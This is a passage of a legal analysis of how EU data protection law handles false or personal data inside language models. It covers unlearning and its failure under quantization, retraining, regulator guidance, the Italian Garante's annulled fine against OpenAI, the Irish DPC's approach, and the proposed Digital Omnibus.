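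It is harder to know whether the old fact has gone. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning methods to models trained on news articles and Harry Potter books, then quantized the models, which means storing each weight less precisely to save memory. With methods designed to protect the models' other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before quantization, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding often gives them the same values they would have had without unlearning.

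Companies routinely quantize models to make them cheaper to run, so a supposedly deleted birth date could return without anybody attacking the model. Ordinary ChatGPT users cannot quantize OpenAI's models themselves. The EDPB's anonymity test also covers extraction directly from the weights. A company that relies on unlearning would therefore have to test both the weights and the chatbot, and test them again after quantizing the model. Hamburg's commissioner would require only that the chatbot's answers be right.

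**Retraining.** The company removes the wrong date from the training dataset and trains a new model. If it finds every copy, the new model cannot have learned the date from that dataset, which would satisfy the EDPB's reading as fully as any method can. The company must also stop using the old model. Hamburg's reading never requires retraining, although the commissioner expects companies to respect people's rights in the training data.

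Finding every copy is a serious obstacle, because a page may give the date without his full name or spell the name differently. If the model guessed the date, retraining may produce another guess. The same problem affects noyb's claim that only retraining the entire model could ensure the output about Holmen is gone. Retraining could remove true details about his family if they were in the dataset, but the next model might still invent a different crime. For invented statements, search and a well-designed filter probably protect the person better than retraining, the most expensive remedy.

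### What regulators expect short of retraining

The EDPB mentions unlearning in Opinion 28/2024, but not as a general duty. Paragraph 102 lists ways a developer can make it easier for people to exercise their rights. The developer can wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, let people opt out without giving a reason, or grant erasure even where none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. It can also let people report that a model has reproduced their data, and then assess which unlearning techniques might help. For models already in use, paragraph 107 mentions erasing personal data from outputs and using techniques after training to remove or suppress that data.

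The EDPB lists unlearning among the mitigating measures that can help a company pass the balancing test for legitimate interest, and warns against confusing these with measures that the GDPR requires anyway. A company therefore does not break the law merely because it has no unlearning programme. But if a model's weights contain someone's data, that person has a valid ground for erasure and no exception applies, the company must erase the data, even though unlearning is listed as optional.

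France's CNIL gave more practical advice in its February 2025 recommendations on people's rights. If a model is not anonymous, the developer should try to find out whether it has memorised data about the person, for example by querying it. If the developer still has the training data, the CNIL regards retraining as the way to correct or erase what the model retained, provided this is not disproportionate. A developer that retrains regularly can deal with several requests at once. If the developer no longer has the data or retraining would be disproportionate, it can use output filters if it shows that they are effective and robust. The CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained.

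The CNIL therefore agrees with the EDPB that data protection rights can apply to the model itself, but in many cases it would accept a remedy that the Hamburg authority would also accept. In Schrems's case, the CNIL would probably not require OpenAI to retrain a large model over one birth date. OpenAI would have to explain why retraining was disproportionate and show that its filter worked. It could adopt a general rule that ChatGPT gives a living person's birth date only when it has found the date in a reliable source. This would prevent the error for everyone and leave the rest of Schrems's biography available.

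One case closed by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) shows what a person may get in practice. In June 2023, a Dutch complainant asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data used to train its models, and later objected to that use. According to the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data were unstructured and not indexed by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It then promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant did not respond to the DPC's final letter, so the DPC treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. The record mentions no change to any model OpenAI had already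 trained.

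## What an authority can order, and which authority may order it

If the company refuses Dr Varga's request, a supervisory authority can overrule it. Under Article 58(2) of the GDPR, an authority can order a company to grant a person's request, to correct or erase data, or to stop processing data temporarily or permanently. It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the GDPR's basic principles, violating people's rights, or disobeying an order.

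### Ordering a company to delete a model

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB applied these powers to models that a developer trained without a valid legal basis. An authority can fine the developer, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, paragraph 114 allows the authority to order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model itself, or both, provided this is proportionate. The authority may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. It may also consider whether the developer could remedy the breach by other means, such as retraining.

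Deleting a large commercial model is therefore a last resort. An authority could hardly justify it for Dr Varga alone, who appears on one page of an enormous dataset. It would more plausibly order the company to remove the page, train the next model without it, and keep the claim out of answers. Deletion is more plausible for a small model trained mainly on stolen medical records, because the breach would be serious and the model fairly cheap to replace.

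An authority does not need a complaint to order erasure. The Court of Justice confirmed this in March 2024, in a case about a Budapest district that had collected residents' data for a pandemic aid scheme. This matters for AI training because most people in a dataset do not know they are in it. National law can add restrictions. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that prohibits using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

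A deletion order has limited effect once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can delete its own copy, and Article 19 requires it to tell recipients about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But it has no practical way to delete the copies that others have downloaded.

### Using a model after unlawful training

The EDPB used three scenarios to address whether a company can lawfully keep using an unlawfully trained model if no authority orders deletion.

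In the first case, the developer runs its own model, which still contains personal data. The unlawful training does not automatically make this use unlawful. The authority has to examine whether training and use serve separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test, for instance because people would not expect their data to be used this way.

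In the second scenario, a company other than the developer, such as a booking site for dentists that has licensed the model, runs it. The booking site must carry out its own appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and check more thoroughly if the risks to people are greater. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive. When weighing the site's legitimate interest, the authority should also consider any filters that the developer built in and the site cannot bypass.

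In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect later use. The GDPR still covers personal data that users type into the system, but the unlawful training does not make processing that data unlawful.

This last result is the same as the HmbBfDI's third thesis, that a breach during training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model. The HmbBfDI and the EDPB also agree that developers must comply with the GDPR while training. But the HmbBfDI applies its thesis to every language model, while the EDPB applies the result only to models that pass its anonymity test.

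Whether a model is anonymous makes less practical difference than it might seem, because the EDPB does not say that unlawful training always prevents later use. An authority could reject a developer's claim that its model is anonymous and still let the developer run it, if the authority found the breach minor and the safeguards good.

The EDPB left unclear whether an authority can order a company to delete an anonymous model that was trained unlawfully. In paragraph 133, it says that authorities keep their corrective powers over the training even if the model is now anonymous, and it refers back to the paragraph that lists deletion of the model among those powers. Read literally, this would let an authority order the deletion of a model that the company may lawfully use. Such an order would be hard to defend as proportionate, since deleting an anonymous model protects nobody's data and the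 authority can punish the breach with a fine.

### Italy's ban and fine

The Garante is the only European data protection authority known to have fined OpenAI over ChatGPT. Its case followed a fault on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the Garante issued its emergency ban on 30 March, citing this breach and concerns about the legal basis for processing, the information given to users and age checks. OpenAI suspended access from Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, on conditions that included providing the tools for correction and erasure and, by 15 May, running an information campaign in the Italian media.

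The investigation continued, and on 26 January 2024 the Garante notified OpenAI of formal charges. On 15 February, Ireland's DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante kept the case, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

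The law firm analysis in ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) lists the breaches that the Garante found:

- OpenAI did not notify it of the March 2023 data breach;
- OpenAI lacked a legal basis for training its models;
- its privacy policy was inadequate;
- it had no system for verifying users' ages;
- it did not carry out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

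The fine did not rest on any finding about erasure, rectification or accuracy. The charges of January 2024 cited Article 5, which contains the accuracy principle, but the final decision relied only on the parts of Article 5 about lawfulness, transparency and accountability. Even if a court had upheld the fine, the ruling would not have established what OpenAI must do about a false statement. The finding on legal basis could have helped some people indirectly, because unlawful processing is a ground for erasure.

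The Garante had also sent the DPC its files on infringements it considered ongoing. False answers about people would fit that description, but ADVANT Nctm does not identify the infringements.

### Why the court annulled the fine

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the entire order, including the media campaign. It examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was that the Garante had no jurisdiction. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had breached the GDPR.

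The court relied on EDPB Opinion 8/2019, which covers companies that establish or move their main EU office while a case is pending. In the EDPB's view, such a case passes to the new lead authority unless an authority has already issued a final decision. The DPC had been OpenAI's lead authority for almost nine months when the Garante issued the fine, so the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to the DPC.

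The Garante had argued that it was punishing infringements that ended before 15 February 2024, when it still had jurisdiction. It said the EDPB's rule applied only to infringements that continued after the change, citing the EDPB's statement that the problem arose "mainly" in continuing cases. The court drew the opposite conclusion, because "mainly" implies that the problem also arises in other cases.

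The court's more substantial objection was that, under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to decide whether an infringement had ended, which is part of the merits, before knowing which authority could investigate it. A single date is easier to apply. The Garante also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it, but the court replied that the law had not changed and that the only new fact was OpenAI's EU establishment.

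The court also found that none of the exceptions to the lead authority rule applied. The case also affected people outside Italy, the fine was not an urgent temporary measure, and the DPC had not declined the case. Other national authorities that had opened investigations into OpenAI had already sent their files to the DPC.

The ruling allows a company to take a case at an advanced stage away from a regulator by opening an office in another country, which gives companies an incentive to open one. However, the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban. The ruling also gives considerable practical weight to a non-binding EDPB opinion, which, according to ADVANT Nctm, the court treated as an authoritative guide to interpretation. The court split the legal costs between the parties because the issues were new.

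The Garante could appeal the judgment only to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, and only on points of law. No appeal is known. ADVANT Nctm's June 2026 analysis mentions none and describes the Italian part of the case as closed "for now".

### What the DPC has done

The DPC is therefore the most important authority for complaints about ChatGPT, including those of Schrems and Holmen. It has treated companies differently. In 2025 it opened new inquiries into X's use of European users' data to train AI models, while continuing "regulatory engagement" with OpenAI, Meta and LinkedIn, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*. An inquiry can end in an order or a fine. The DPC describes its supervision work as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. In that work, its staff review a product before launch and try to change the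 design.

*Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (DPC, 2026), the announcement of the DPC's September review, reports that the DPC engaged with companies, including OpenAI, on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these engagements led to recommendations. The announcement also reports improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, adds that 72% of the supervision decisions involved transparency.

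The review has a chapter on the right to object but none on rectification, erasure or accuracy, perhaps partly because it covers supervision and not complaints. As a result, the lead authority for OpenAI has published much more about how companies should prepare to train a model than about what they must do when the model generates a false statement about someone.

Critics say the DPC is too slow and too lenient. noyb claims that the DPC has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large technology companies. That figure is weak evidence of leniency, because billions of euros in fines are under appeal and collection depends on the courts as well as the DPC. A complaint about Meta, cited by PPC Land, is stronger evidence for the criticism. The complainant filed it on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, and in January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the DPC had to investigate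 further. In the WhatsApp case, the other authorities pushed the DPC to impose a much higher fine than it had planned, and it eventually imposed €225 million.

The DPC argues that early engagement is the most effective way to achieve responsible innovation. This argument has some force for language models because keeping data out of training is much easier than removing it from the weights. In an example the DPC (2026) gave on 4 December, several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' AI agents could read, including messages from people who did not know about the agent. After talks with the DPC, the companies promised not to do so. The DPC stated that such training would breach the GDPR and that it would take further action if necessary.

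A formal inquiry might have taken years, and the companies could have trained several models in the meantime. But this kind of success does little for Dr Varga, who needs a decision on her complaint because a company has already used her page. An authority can engage early and also decide complaints promptly, but the DPC is not known to have decided either the Schrems or the Holmen complaint.

### The Digital Omnibus

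The Digital Omnibus could make it much harder for the DPC to repeat one of the Garante's main findings, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training. The clause on legitimate interest began as Article 88c of the Commission's proposal.

The member states rejected the article in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But similar language was back in a compromise text of 21 May (Tar and Newman, 2026), and the Council's position of 21 October includes it as Article 88bis.

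The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged. White reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had also opposed the Commission's change to it. The definition determines whether a person has any rights over a dataset or model, so narrowing it could have weakened all of those rights. A new Article 25a keeps part of the Commission's idea. According to Cornelißen, data with codes in place of names would not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them, which resembles the Court of Justice's approach in *EDPS v SRB*.

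*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's main objection, Cornelißen writes, was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly. Germany was not defending erasure rights; noyb's *KI* (2026) had reported in September that it wanted to limit people's rights to information, rectification and erasure against AI companies. Neither Cornelißen nor noyb reports such limits on rectification or erasure in the text the Council agreed.

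The Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

noyb objects that Article 88bis would presume that an AI company's interests override those of the people concerned. The presumption would extend to people who were never the company's customers and to posts they wrote decades ago. noyb also dismisses the safeguards that the Council added, including the right to object, because the GDPR already provides them. The industry group EAIF had defended the Commission's earlier version. EAIF (2026) argued that the balancing test would remain mandatory and that the article would create no exception for AI.

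If Cornelißen is right that the balancing test would still apply, noyb goes too far in saying the processing would automatically be lawful. But a regulator would find it harder to rule against a company if the law expressly said that legitimate interest can justify AI development.

### Which grounds for erasure would narrow

The ground of **unlawful processing** would narrow most. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set three conditions for a developer that relies on legitimate interest: the interest must be legitimate, the personal data must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not override it. Article 88bis would largely settle the first condition in developers' favour. A person could still dispute the other two, unless noyb's reading of the balancing test prevails. If authorities found training unlawful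 less often, they could also consider ordering a model's deletion in fewer cases. Training done before the change would presumably remain subject to the old rules.

The withdrawn-consent ground for erasure would keep its wording but narrow in practice, because Article 88bis would make it easier for a company to claim another legal basis. Companies would also have less reason to ask for consent.

The **right to object** would remain, and under Cornelißen's reading it would widen. An objection is most useful before training starts. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu) calls the right largely theoretical after that, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

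The grounds for erasure covering data no longer needed, legal duties to erase and children's data would not change. A person could use the first to seek erasure of their data from a training dataset that a company keeps after it has finished using the dataset.

Dr Varga would lose less than most people in the dataset, because her main argument is that the statement is false, and the right to rectification and the accuracy principle do not depend on the legal basis for training. Someone who complains only that a company trained on true information without asking would lose much more, and would have to rely mainly on an objection.

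However, Dr Varga might find it harder to obtain evidence. She would use an access request to try to find out whether the 2019 news page was in the training dataset, and the Council also wants to make it easier for companies to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive.
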